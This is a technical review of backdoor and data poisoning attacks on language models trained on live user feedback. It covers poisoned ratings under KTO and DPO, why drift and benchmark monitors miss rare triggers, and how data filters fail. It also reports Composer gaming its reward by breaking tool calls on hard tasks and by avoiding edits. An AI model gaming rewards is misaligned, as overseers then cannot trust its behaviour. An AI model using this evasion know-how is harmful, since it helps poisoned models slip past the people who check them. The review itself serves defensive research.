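The attacker used prompts that sometimes led the model to produce an unwanted response, then rated those responses up and the sound ones down. Getting the unwanted response was not hard, since the three models the team tried produced it in 43% to 68% of attempts. The team then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, on a mix of the poisoned ratings and a public set of ordinary preference data.

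Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that needs only a positive or negative rating for each response. Its loss is

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · [ log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ) − z₀ ] )

The rating f is +1 or −1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P_old is the probability under the model before this training, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes, and z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. A positive rating makes the whole response more likely, much as a supervised example would, and a negative rating makes it less likely. A user can therefore turn a response into a training target by rating it, without having written it.

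In one experiment, the false claims were invented financial news. When the model had to choose between a false statement and a true one, it chose the false one 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, compared with 34% without poison. With 200 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 2,000, it chose the false one 80.7% of the time. The rate was therefore only about eight percentage points lower with half as many poisoned ratings and more than five times as much clean data. This suggests that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as in supervised training.

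Hillel and colleagues' argument that the high baseline makes their result conservative is doubtful, because a model that already picks the false claim a third of the time might be easier to push further. But the attack also worked from a much lower baseline. On questions about invented animals, 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000 raised the share of false choices from 5% to as much as 65%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

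The attack did much worse when the model had to answer in its own words. For the false news and the invented animals, the team tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples, the model answered much as it had before training. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. An attacker would rarely supply half of a company's feedback, and people who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually offer it two statements to choose from. The 73% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often users would see the false claim.

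Differences in training may explain part of the gap. For the open-ended tests, the team used a fifth of the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model otherwise became unstable. A lower learning rate made poisoning harder in Souly and colleagues' experiments, although the extra passes in the open-ended tests should have partly offset this effect.

Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training a model to favour something it can already do is easier than training it to state a new fact. If so, the most practical attacks through ratings would reinforce flaws the model already has.

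The attack was also weak under direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. The same amount of poison produced the false claim about an invented animal in 11% of forced choices and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. They adjusted the training settings only as needed to keep DPO stable, so different settings might give a different result. On this evidence, a system that trains on thumbs-up ratings is more vulnerable than one that trains on pairs.

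The trigger in these experiments is a topic, so anyone who asks about the invented event or animal could see the false claim. If the trigger were a secret phrase, only someone who knew the phrase would be likely to activate the backdoor. An attack on a topic can therefore reach more people, but they may also notice the false claim and rate it down. Their ratings would be clean data that contains the trigger, and such data directly weakens a backdoor. The ordinary data in the study came from a general collection and probably contained little of this. In a real product, the number of honest ratings might range from thousands for a false claim about a famous company to none for one about an obscure software library.

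### Conditions learned from a faulty reward

Live rewards can teach a model a conditional behaviour without any attacker. Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and sometimes it writes an invalid call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training, so they could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

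Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If the chance of success is q, a real attempt earns on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A broken call receives zero reward, so it is the better choice whenever q is below one half. The same calculation taught Tab to suggest nothing when users would probably reject its suggestion. Cursor intended that behavior in Tab but did not want Composer to make broken tool calls.

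The discarded examples could not reinforce the broken calls directly. The penalties for failed attempts probably made the behaviour more common. Each penalty makes the failed response less likely and so makes the alternatives more likely, including a broken call that is never penalised.

Composer broke calls when a task was probably too hard for it. Nobody chose that condition, and it has no fixed wording that a developer could search for in the training data. Breaking a call had no advantage on easier tasks, so an evaluation with only easier tasks could have missed the problem. Jackson and colleagues fixed it by including broken calls as negative examples.

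A second fault discouraged editing. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Clarifying questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them instead of editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. An average could reveal this behaviour because it was common, but would not reveal a rare backdoor.

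Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training because real users object when the model doesn't do its job. This is convincing for faults that users notice, such as a broken tool call, but less convincing for the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' study. That code does what the user asked, so it might earn a good reward from users who don't notice the flaw.

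A live system may also contain cues that tests lack. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that the model could sometimes detect that it was in a fake environment. Training on real interactions reduces this mismatch, but a behaviour that depends on cues in the real environment could still not appear in simulated tests.

Cursor's experience shows that live rewards can create conditional behaviour, but it is weak evidence about small-scale poisoning. The faulty rule applied to every user and every difficult task, so it pushed the model in the same direction across far more interactions than the few hundred conversations an attacker might control.

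### From supervised training to live reinforcement learning

The near-constant numbers that Souly and colleagues found come from supervised training. Reinforcement learning can reward a response only after the model has produced it, which probably helped to protect Rando and Tramèr's chat model. The policy gradient shows how large this obstacle can be. For a prompt x, its average is a sum over all possible responses y:

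Σ P(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log P(y | x)

The factor P(y | x) matters a lot for rare behaviours. If the chatbot answers an English question in German once in 100,000 attempts, an attacker who asks 50 questions about Marsh has about a 0.05% chance of getting any German answer to reward. In supervised training, the same attacker could supply 50 German answers directly.

An attacker can ask for German explicitly. The reward then applies to a prompt containing both Marsh's name and the request, so the habit has to spread to questions that contain only the name. Hillel and colleagues found that this sort of spread can happen, but much less reliably in open-ended answers than in forced choices.

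A reward also carries less information than a written answer, because a supervised example specifies every token, while a reward may be a single number for a long series of actions. Cursor reports that some of Composer 2.5's attempts at a task run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it difficult to tell which tokens led to the reward. A poisoned reward would have the same problem, since most of its effect could fall on steps unrelated to the attacker's goal. Direct corrections like those in OpenClaw-RL would reduce this difficulty for both honest users and attackers.

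Batch size may matter even more. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward signal as noisy and say they need large batches to see progress. In the supervised experiments, a larger dataset meant more training steps at the same batch size. In a live loop, the data goes out of date as soon as the weights change, so a developer with more traffic has a reason to use larger batches instead of more steps.

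Suppose two services each receive ten poisoned ratings per cycle, one among 10,000 rated conversations and the other among a million. If each service trains on the whole cycle's data in a single step, with the same learning rate, each poisoned rating has a hundredth as much influence at the larger service, because the program averages the gradient over the batch. Clean data can therefore dilute the poison when it makes batches larger, but not when it only adds steps.

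Optimisers that rescale their steps would weaken the protection a larger service gets from averaging over more conversations. If random variation between users dominates the gradient, averaging over 100 times as many conversations makes that variation about ten times smaller, and the optimiser compensates by taking relatively larger steps. By this rough calculation, an attacker at the larger service would need about ten times as many poisoned ratings, rather than the 100 times as many needed to keep the same share of ratings.

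Some evidence suggests otherwise. Clarke and colleagues' model learned one backdoor only at the largest batch size they tested, though the training was supervised and that batch size was only 256. Reinforcement learning might also do little to remove a backdoor introduced another way, since it left existing backdoors almost unchanged in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. A developer who trains first on stored interactions and then on live rewards could therefore introduce a backdoor in the first stage and fail to remove it in the second.

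Large batches protect a model only if many people contribute to them. The OpenClaw-RL experiments trained after every 16 samples, so one persistent user could supply a large part of a batch. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Each version would learn from a smaller group of users, so each user would have more influence over the weights.

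## Why average drift measures barely move

A developer who keeps a vetted checkpoint can compare each new version of the model with it, usually by averaging how much the two models' responses differ across a set of monitoring inputs. This works well for detecting broad changes in behaviour but badly for detecting a backdoor, because the trigger appears in so few inputs that even a complete change in the model's responses to them barely affects the average.

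### Drift on a single input

The standard measure is KL divergence. For one input x it is

D(x) = Σ_y P_new(y | x) · ln [ P_new(y | x) / P_vet(y | x) ]

The sum covers every possible response y. P_new is the updated model's probability of giving that response, and P_vet is the vetted checkpoint's. D(x) is zero if the two models have identical probabilities, and large if the updated model often gives responses that were very unlikely under the vetted checkpoint. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. There are too many possible responses to compute the full sum, so the developer samples some from the updated model and averages the logarithm over those.

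Suppose the vetted Marsh chatbot would answer an English question in German once in 100,000 attempts, and the updated one does so 95% of the time when the question mentions Marsh. The change of language alone then contributes

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.00001) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.99999) ≈ 10.7 nats

Differences in wording would add to the 10.7 nats, but most of that total falls on the first word or two, because the vetted checkpoint would also continue in German once an answer had begun in German. A developer who averages the total over a 100-token answer gets about 0.1 nats per token, which looks harmless.

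*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues for measuring total KL divergence for this reason. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train a language model that played a teacher, with total KL divergence limited to 10 or 20. The teacher's behaviour still became simpler and worse, partly because staying silent added very little to the total. Under the same limit, longer chats had lower divergence per token, but empty replies were at least as frequent.

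### What averaging does

Let ε be the trigger frequency, the share of monitoring inputs that contain the trigger. If D₀ is the mean drift on ordinary inputs and D₁ the mean drift on triggered ones, then

average drift = (1 − ε) · D₀ + ε · D₁

Take D₀ = 0.5 nats and D₁ = 200, which is far more than a change of language requires. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, the average is

0.99999 · 0.5 + 0.00001 · 200 ≈ 0.502

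Without the backdoor, the average drift would be 0.5, so the backdoor raises it by about 0.4%. With the 10.7 nats from the Marsh example, the rise is 0.02%.

The table keeps D₀ at 0.5 and D₁ at 200. Its last column gives the number of randomly chosen inputs needed for a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger.

| Trigger frequency | Average drift (nats) | Rise due to the backdoor | Inputs needed |
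|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.495 | 399% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.700 | 40% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.520 | 4% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.502 | 0.4% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5002 | 0.04% | 3,000,000 |

Useful training also moves the average by unpredictable amounts, so a developer can't tell whether a rise of 0.4% is abnormal. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about a billion weights on three clean tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions and doing arithmetic. Each task had only 500 training examples. After each task, they measured the KL divergence of the model's next-token predictions from the original model's, averaged over a fixed set of reference prompts.

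| Model | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
| Qwen | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |
| Llama | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

For Qwen's first task, the standard deviation between random seeds was 0.23 nats, more than 100 times the 0.002 nats that the backdoor adds in the worked example.

High drift did not reliably mean a worse model, either. Qwen's drift rose almost ninefold after the arithmetic training, while its average accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. Across 18 checkpoints, models that had drifted further tended to be less accurate, but the link was strong with one task order and weak when Paula and colleagues reversed the order. They would like to use drift thresholds to trigger an automatic return to an earlier checkpoint, but say this needs more validation first.

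Backdoored models can also drift far less than clean ones. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a mean drift of 0.000015 nats on eight reference prompts for a backdoored model, compared with 0.057 between two clean versions of a different model whose training differed only in the random seed. The backdoor came from editing the weights directly, so the result does not show how much drift poisoned data would cause.

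No published study seems to have tracked average drift in a continual fine-tuning stream with a small amount of poison. The formula is exact, but realistic values for D₀, D₁ and ε have to come from indirect measurements like these.

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It studies a council of models whose members can turn dishonest. A monitor compared the members' error patterns in two time windows and scored the drift from 0 to 1. Drift was 0.036 when a tenth of the later window was contaminated, 0.074 when a fifth was, and 0.358 when all of it was. The increase is almost exactly linear, as the formula predicts. Comparing two clean windows already gave 0.033, so contamination below about a tenth could go unnoticed, and the poisoned share of the Marsh stream is a hundredth of that.

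### Including the trigger in the sample

The chance that n randomly chosen inputs all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). It falls to 5% when n = ln 20 / ε, which is about 3/ε. This gives the last column of the first table.

A busy service could collect 300,000 inputs. Cursor Tab alone was handling more than a thousand times as many requests a day. Detection is harder when the trigger never occurs in the monitoring inputs. If the developer uses a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and none mentions Marsh, ε is zero for that set, and running it every week for a year will not help. Sampling live traffic doesn't help either if the trigger is a secret phrase the attacker has not yet used.

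The developer has a better chance of finding the triggered inputs by checking prompts from the training stream. Ten of each week's 10,000 conversations contain Marsh's name, so ε is 0.001, and a check of the whole week's prompts is sure to include them. With D₁ at 10.7 nats, the average would still rise by only 2%, but the developer could find the triggered inputs among the prompts checked. Monitoring only a held-out group of users, like the one in OpenAI's validation set, could easily miss them.

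### Maximum, subgroup and count

If one question about Marsh does land in a sample of 10,000, again with D₁ = 200, the mean rises by 4%, which is easy to miss. The maximum jumps to 200, but the 99th percentile barely changes because a hundred inputs in the sample lie above it.

A larger sample makes the backdoor only slightly easier to detect from mean drift. With 300,000 inputs, about three would contain the trigger. If drift on ordinary inputs had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the random error of the mean would be about 0.0015 nats, nearly as much as the 0.002 that the backdoor adds. A single triggered input would be enough to raise the maximum drift.

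The highest drift is hard to interpret because clean updates also produce extreme values. A model that has learned a new fact or format may give answers that the vetted checkpoint would almost never give. The 10.7 nats from a change of language would stand out against Qwen's early average of 0.4 in Paula and colleagues' experiments, but hardly against Gemma's final average of 8. A developer would therefore do better to read the hundred inputs with the highest drift than to set an alarm on the single highest one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) likewise scores each prompt separately, by how much two models differ on it.

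Averaging drift within subgroups can reveal a backdoor that the overall average hides, but only if the grouping happens to isolate the trigger. If questions about fictional characters make up one input in 1,000, and one in 100 of those mentions Marsh, the trigger frequency is 0.00001 overall but 0.01 within the group. With D₁ at 10.7 nats, the group's average rises by about 20%, compared with 0.02% for the whole set. Grouping by topic would not help detect a backdoor tied to a date in the system prompt, and with thousands of groups, some will show large changes by chance.

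What the developer compares also matters. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the first token of one model's answers across groups of prompts, looking for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Harmful requests differed from harmless ones much more without the trigger than with it. Refusals tended to begin with "Sorry", while answers to harmless and triggered requests often began with "Sure", so the backdoor made harmful requests look more like harmless ones. Comparing the suspect model with a vetted checkpoint on the same triggered request would probably have shown the difference. First-token comparisons would also miss a backdoor that begins an answer normally and inserts insecure code later.

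Another option is to count changes in the type of outcome. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two consecutive versions choose differently between, for example, answering, refusing and passing a request to a person:

D = probability that g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g is the type of outcome. The measure is still an average, so a rare trigger barely changes it, but it comes with a list of the individual requests that changed. The proposal also includes testing each update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one. The measure misses any change that leaves the type of outcome the same. To catch an answer that switches to German, for example, the developer would have to record the language as well.

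The same choice arises when developers monitor a model's inputs rather than its responses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) names poisoned feedback as a cause of model drift. To detect shifts in the inputs, it recommends both an overall measure, such as KL divergence from a trusted baseline, and a chart of how often users make each kind of request. If questions about Marsh rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the resulting KL divergence is about 0.0014 nats, while the chart shows a tenfold increase.

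### Penalties that anchor training to a reference model

Developers also use KL divergence during training, to stop a model from moving too far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training maximises

average over prompts x of [ reward(x) − β · KL( P_new(· | x) ‖ P_ref(· | x) ) ]

P_ref is a reference model, often the one from supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the vetted checkpoint serves as the reference, the penalty discourages drift from that checkpoint. But the penalty is also an average over prompts, so a backdoor adds only β · ε · D₁ to it.

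The reward is averaged over the same prompts, though, so the attacker's gain shrinks by the same factor ε. However rare the trigger is, the new behaviour yields a net gain if its extra reward on a triggered prompt exceeds β · D₁. With β at 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the switch to German would incur a penalty of about half a unit of reward. A penalty of this kind can stop only backdoors whose extra reward is smaller than that.

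The rarity of the trigger becomes a problem if the developer computes the penalty on a separate set of general prompts. The poisoned examples still push the model towards the backdoor, but none of the prompts used for the penalty contain the trigger. The penalty therefore counteracts the backdoor only to the extent that learning it also changes the model's outputs on other prompts.

A limit on average drift, checked after training, is just as weak. If a fraction ε of inputs contain the trigger, a limit of d nats allows drift of up to d/ε on those inputs, which is 50,000 nats when d is 0.5 and ε is 0.00001. To rule out a switch to German at that frequency, the developer would need a limit near 0.0001 nats. Every clean update that Paula and colleagues measured had an average drift more than 3,000 times that limit.

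Average KL divergence does provide a guarantee, but one about averages. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. If some score has a range of width M, and the average drift is d, then the average score can change by at most

M · √(d/2)

For a rate of harmful answers, M is 1, so a drift of 0.5 nats allows the rate to change by as much as 50 percentage points. A backdoor with a trigger frequency of 0.00001 can raise the overall rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so it satisfies even a very strict bound on that change while changing every triggered answer.

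Some training programs also clip the logarithms in the penalty to keep a few extreme values from making training unstable. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), clipping creates an error that depends on how often extreme values occur and does not shrink with more prompts. A backdoor produces such values, and a program that clips at 5 nats would count a response of 200 nats as 5.

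Two poisoning experiments included some kind of anchor to a reference model. Hillel and colleagues trained with KTO, whose loss compares the new model with a reference model throughout training. When they wrote the poisoned examples directly instead of acting as ordinary users, 200 examples among 2,000 were enough to make the model choose an invented fact in 97% of multiple-choice questions and state it in 93% of open-ended answers. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their credential-stealing agents an extra round of reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. The attack success rate for the smaller model was 99.7% in both cases. For the larger model, it was 99.9% with the penalty and 99.8% without it. This experiment is a weak test of anchoring because the attacker also rewarded the theft and the reference model probably already had the backdoor, in which case the anchor would help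 preserve it.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark score is an average over test questions, so the same formula applies. Cursor relies on scores like these to check that a new version of Composer has not become significantly worse. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the backdoor can affect the score only through side effects.

The side effects have been small. The KTO model that chose the invented fact 97% of the time scored 62.9% on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% before the poisoning. Souly and colleagues ran eight benchmarks on a poisoned Pythia model, and no score moved by more than 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change was on a logic test, and it was smaller than the 0.015 difference between their own score for the unpoisoned model and the published one. However, they tested the poisoned model after five poisoned batches followed by 995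 clean ones, and a fresh backdoor might have had larger side effects.

Clean fine-tuning can do far more damage. Souly and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, either all clean or with 100 poisoned ones. Each figure comes from 100 questions.

| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
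| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless but alarming questions), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

On all three tests of ability, the clean model did worse than the poisoned one. A developer who rejected whichever version had lost more ability would have released the one with the backdoor. Part of the drop in scores came from the question format, because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models had trouble answering with a letter. The poisoned model may have kept more of its ability because its training data was more varied. It refused more harmless questions, but with 100 questions, a gap of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

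Pallakonda and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training a benign model with the same recipe and conversations, but without the poisoned half. The poisoned versions of their larger model had average scores within 0.6 percentage points of the original's across 18 benchmarks. Their scores on one tool-use test fell by 6 to 8 points, but the benign model's score fell by a similar amount, so the poison did not cause the drop.

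Pallakonda and colleagues then looked more closely at four benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the larger poisoned model and the benign one scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, the poisoned models scored higher than the benign ones. One sizeable gap appeared on a test of social bias, but only at one model size. It could have been chance, because there was only a single benign model for comparison. They conclude that such benchmarks fail because they "measure average behavior".

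Clarke and colleagues' model never answered in German without the trigger name, so a test made up of ordinary questions without the name would give a German-answer rate of zero, no matter how many questions it included.

### Total weight change

A developer could also measure how far the weights have moved, instead of examining the model's responses. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They measured the size of each update as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and used AUROC to score how well this size separated backdoored models from clean ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a larger update than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

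The scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 for poisoning rates between 1% and 50%. At 50%, where the score was lowest, the backdoored models had usually moved less than the clean ones. Bao and colleagues tested only four backdoored models of each type at each rate, so the scores are rough, but they provide no evidence that update size reveals a backdoor. The backdoor was strong in a separate check with half the examples poisoned, where the models gave toxic answers at least 99.7% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.5% of the time without it.

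Update size did reflect a broader change in behavior. When Bao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests without any trigger, the AUROC for update size was 0.5 with 1% harmful examples, 0.67 with 10% and 0.96 with 100%.

Pallakonda and colleagues had more success using the largest change in any weight matrix instead of an average. They measured change by comparing the distribution of values in each matrix with that in the original model. The largest change was 2.2 times as large in the smaller poisoned model as in its benign counterpart, and 1.5 times as large in the bigger one. But the benign version of the bigger model had changed four times as much as the poisoned version of the smaller one, so no fixed threshold would work for both. The developer needs a clean model trained with the same recipe for comparison, which is hard to get when the suspect data is mixed into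 the training stream. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so the experiment is weak evidence about a poisoned share of 0.1%.

### When averages do react

Average drift rises noticeably only when the trigger is common. With D₀ at 0.5 nats and D₁ at 10.7, the average doubles when about one input in 20 contains the trigger, but rises by only 2% when one in 1,000 does. A backdoor tied to a popular topic, or to a system prompt that many customers use, might show up in an average, but one tied to an obscure name would not.

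Spillover to similar cues raises the average slightly. Suppose that questions with names like Marsh's are 20 times as common as questions about her, and that the chatbot answers a quarter of them in German. These questions add several times as much to the average as the real trigger, but at a trigger frequency of 0.00001 the total rise is still only about 0.1%. Spillover matters more when the model barely learns the condition. Some of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, for example, tried to steal credentials on more than 10% of ordinary requests. An average over ordinary requests would show that, as it would any change that affects most inputs, such as the fall in Composer's edits.

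A trigger can also go from rare to common overnight. The agents in *SilentCall* behaved normally until the system prompt gave a particular year. Before that year, ordinary monitoring inputs do not contain the trigger, so average drift does not reflect the triggered behavior. On January 1 of that year, nearly every request that includes the current date contains the trigger. Average drift would then rise sharply, but the agents would already be sending out credentials.

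## Screening training data before an update

A developer who can't rely on average drift to reveal a backdoor could try to remove the poisoned examples before the update. For the Marsh chatbot, that means finding ten German answers among 10,000 conversations every week, ideally without knowing in advance to look for the name or the German.

Even a good filter has trouble with such small proportions. Let π be the poisoned share of the data, t the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged examples that really are poisoned is

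t · π / [ t · π + f · (1 − π) ]

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates of 3.6% and 7.8% for two filters on clean data. At those rates, the filters would flag about 360 and 780 of every 10,000 clean conversations a week. Even if they also flagged all ten poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read 37 or 79 conversations for each poisoned one. A service with a million conversations a week would have to read or discard tens of thousands of clean ones.

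### Filtering by content

The filter with the lower rate compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset, then flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data. The other filter is a language model that reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and removes every example that fits any of them. Both filters found every poisoned example in an older attack that inserted a strange word into each.

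Draganov and colleagues' own attack was much harder for the filters to detect. A model told to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to ordinary instructions, and the training data contained no obvious reference to the target. Models trained on these answers often named the target when asked about their favourite things. Neither filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the team tuned it with full knowledge of the attack. Without that knowledge, the language-model judge flagged at most 1.2%, a lower rate than on clean data.

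Filtering therefore made little difference to the trained models. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of tests after the team removed a random tenth of the data, and in 66% after the fully informed judge had filtered it. Of the eleven defences the team tried, the only clear success was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples, which stopped the attack for one target out of four. These results show that filters can miss poison. They don't show that a few hundred such examples would be enough for an attack to work, because all the data in the main experiments was poisoned, and half of it was in a version with a trigger.

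Filters have also failed on smaller amounts of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tested three anomaly detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together. It also tested a language-model judge that checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most of these configurations found no poisoned examples.

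Wan and colleagues proposed removing the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that the model would assign poisoned responses a low probability. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measured the loss after two passes through poisoned data, when the model had already learned the poison. On three tasks, the chance that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one was 2.9%, 0% and 0%, so a high-loss filter would have discarded clean data and kept the poison. A developer could instead measure the loss with the vetted checkpoint. Both German answers to English questions and useful new material should then have a high loss.

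Language-model judges may be even less precise on agent data. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a judge that was checking a dataset's quality, not looking for poison, rejected 10.4% of 4,000 benign agent runs. The study concluded that such judges measure "surface suspiciousness". Attackers may also be able to poison the screening model. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, put a backdoor into a safety classifier with a small number of poisoned examples that stayed constant regardless of the training set's size.

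Commercial screening has had similar gaps. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite the company's moderation system. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). Content filters are still worth using against crude attacks, but a batch that passes them may still be unsafe.

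### Measuring each example's influence

Influence functions estimate how much each training example changed a particular prediction. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. Removing one example z would shift those weights by roughly (1/N) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The loss on a test input u would then change by about

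(1/N) · ∇ℓ(u)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

If this number is large and positive, training on z contributed strongly to the model's response to u. Inverting H exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so practical methods approximate the inverse. They also need a trained model, so the developer has to run a trial update, score the examples, remove the suspicious ones and train again.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, Li (2025) flagged training examples whose influence was strong and kept the same sign when the meaning of a text was reversed. If an example teaches the model about sentiment, reversing the sentiment should also reverse the sign of its influence. The sign should stay the same if the example teaches the model to call anything containing a certain name positive.

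The first test used a small T5 model and 50,000 examples, of which 1,000 were poisoned. The method flagged 653 examples, and 23 of them were poisoned. A random selection of 653 would have contained about 13. The false-positive rate was about 1.3%, but the method flagged about 27 clean examples for each poisoned one and missed 977 poisoned examples.

Li reports that removing the flagged examples returned the model's behaviour to nearly that of a clean model. This is surprising because so much poison remained. The attack was also weak to begin with, raising the overall share of positive labels only from 62.1% to 64.4%. Li says the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but chose the 100 test inputs for their high concentration of trigger words. A developer screening a stream would not know which inputs to choose.

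A second test, on school mathematics problems, is more encouraging because it simply used the first 100 test questions. One per cent of the training examples taught a model with 1.3 billion weights to answer with a fixed sentence when a certain name appeared. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained the model, it stopped giving the fixed sentence and its accuracy did not change. But the result depended on how Li reversed the questions, and another wording did not reverse the influence scores. It is also unclear what the reverse of a question about Elena Marsh would be.

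The calculation took up to two hours on one A100 processor for the 50,000 examples in the first test. Li used seven newer H100 processors for the second. Two hours would be a long delay in Composer's five-hour cycle, and Cursor's model is far larger than either model tested.

The formula may also underestimate the influence of poisoned examples that all reinforce the same behavior. When 1,000 examples have firmly established a backdoor, removing any one changes little because the other 999 still reinforce it.

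Tracing poisoned examples is easier once someone has seen the bad behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) started from a prompt that had set off a backdoor and searched 5,000 training examples, 5% of them poisoned, for the cause. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. A developer could use this to clean the data after a user complains about a German answer, but it would not prevent the first such answer.

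### Rewriting every example

A developer can have a language model rewrite every training example instead of deciding which ones to remove, in the hope that rewriting removes the link between trigger and behaviour. Halloran and Bhatt tested this in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (May 2026). For each training example, their program finds the most similar texts in a collection of benign ones and gives them to the rewriting model along with general safety instructions. The developer then trains on the rewritten examples.

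The experiments covered five backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The running times below are for one of these backdoors on the largest model.

| Treatment of the training data | Average attack success rate | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| Rewriting with safety instructions | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
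| Rewriting with safety instructions and benign texts | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |

The full method increased the running time by 38.5%. On a separate clean dataset, it did not lower the models' average scores on seven benchmarks. When 2% of 5,000 examples were malicious but had no trigger, rewriting reduced the share of harmful requests the largest model complied with from 72.0% to 33.4%. The share was 2.1% before any fine-tuning.

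These reductions are substantial, but a backdoor that works almost a third of the time is still harmful, and the average for the largest model was 44.6%. The success of rewriting probably also depends on the behaviour being recognisably harmful. Nothing in the safety instructions would require the rewriting model to change a polite German answer about Marsh, and the example would not make sense without the name. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, where the poison was not visibly harmful, paraphrasing every answer reduced GPT-4.1's mentions of Catholicism only to 44%.

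Rewriting is also a poor fit for live reinforcement learning like Cursor's, because a rewritten response would no longer match the reward.

### Testing part of the data alone

A developer might quarantine a new batch of data, fine-tune a copy of the model on that batch alone, and release the batch for training if the copy behaves well. This test can miss poisoned data because it lacks the contrast that clean data supplies in the real update. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect alone but created a backdoor once the team added clean lists.

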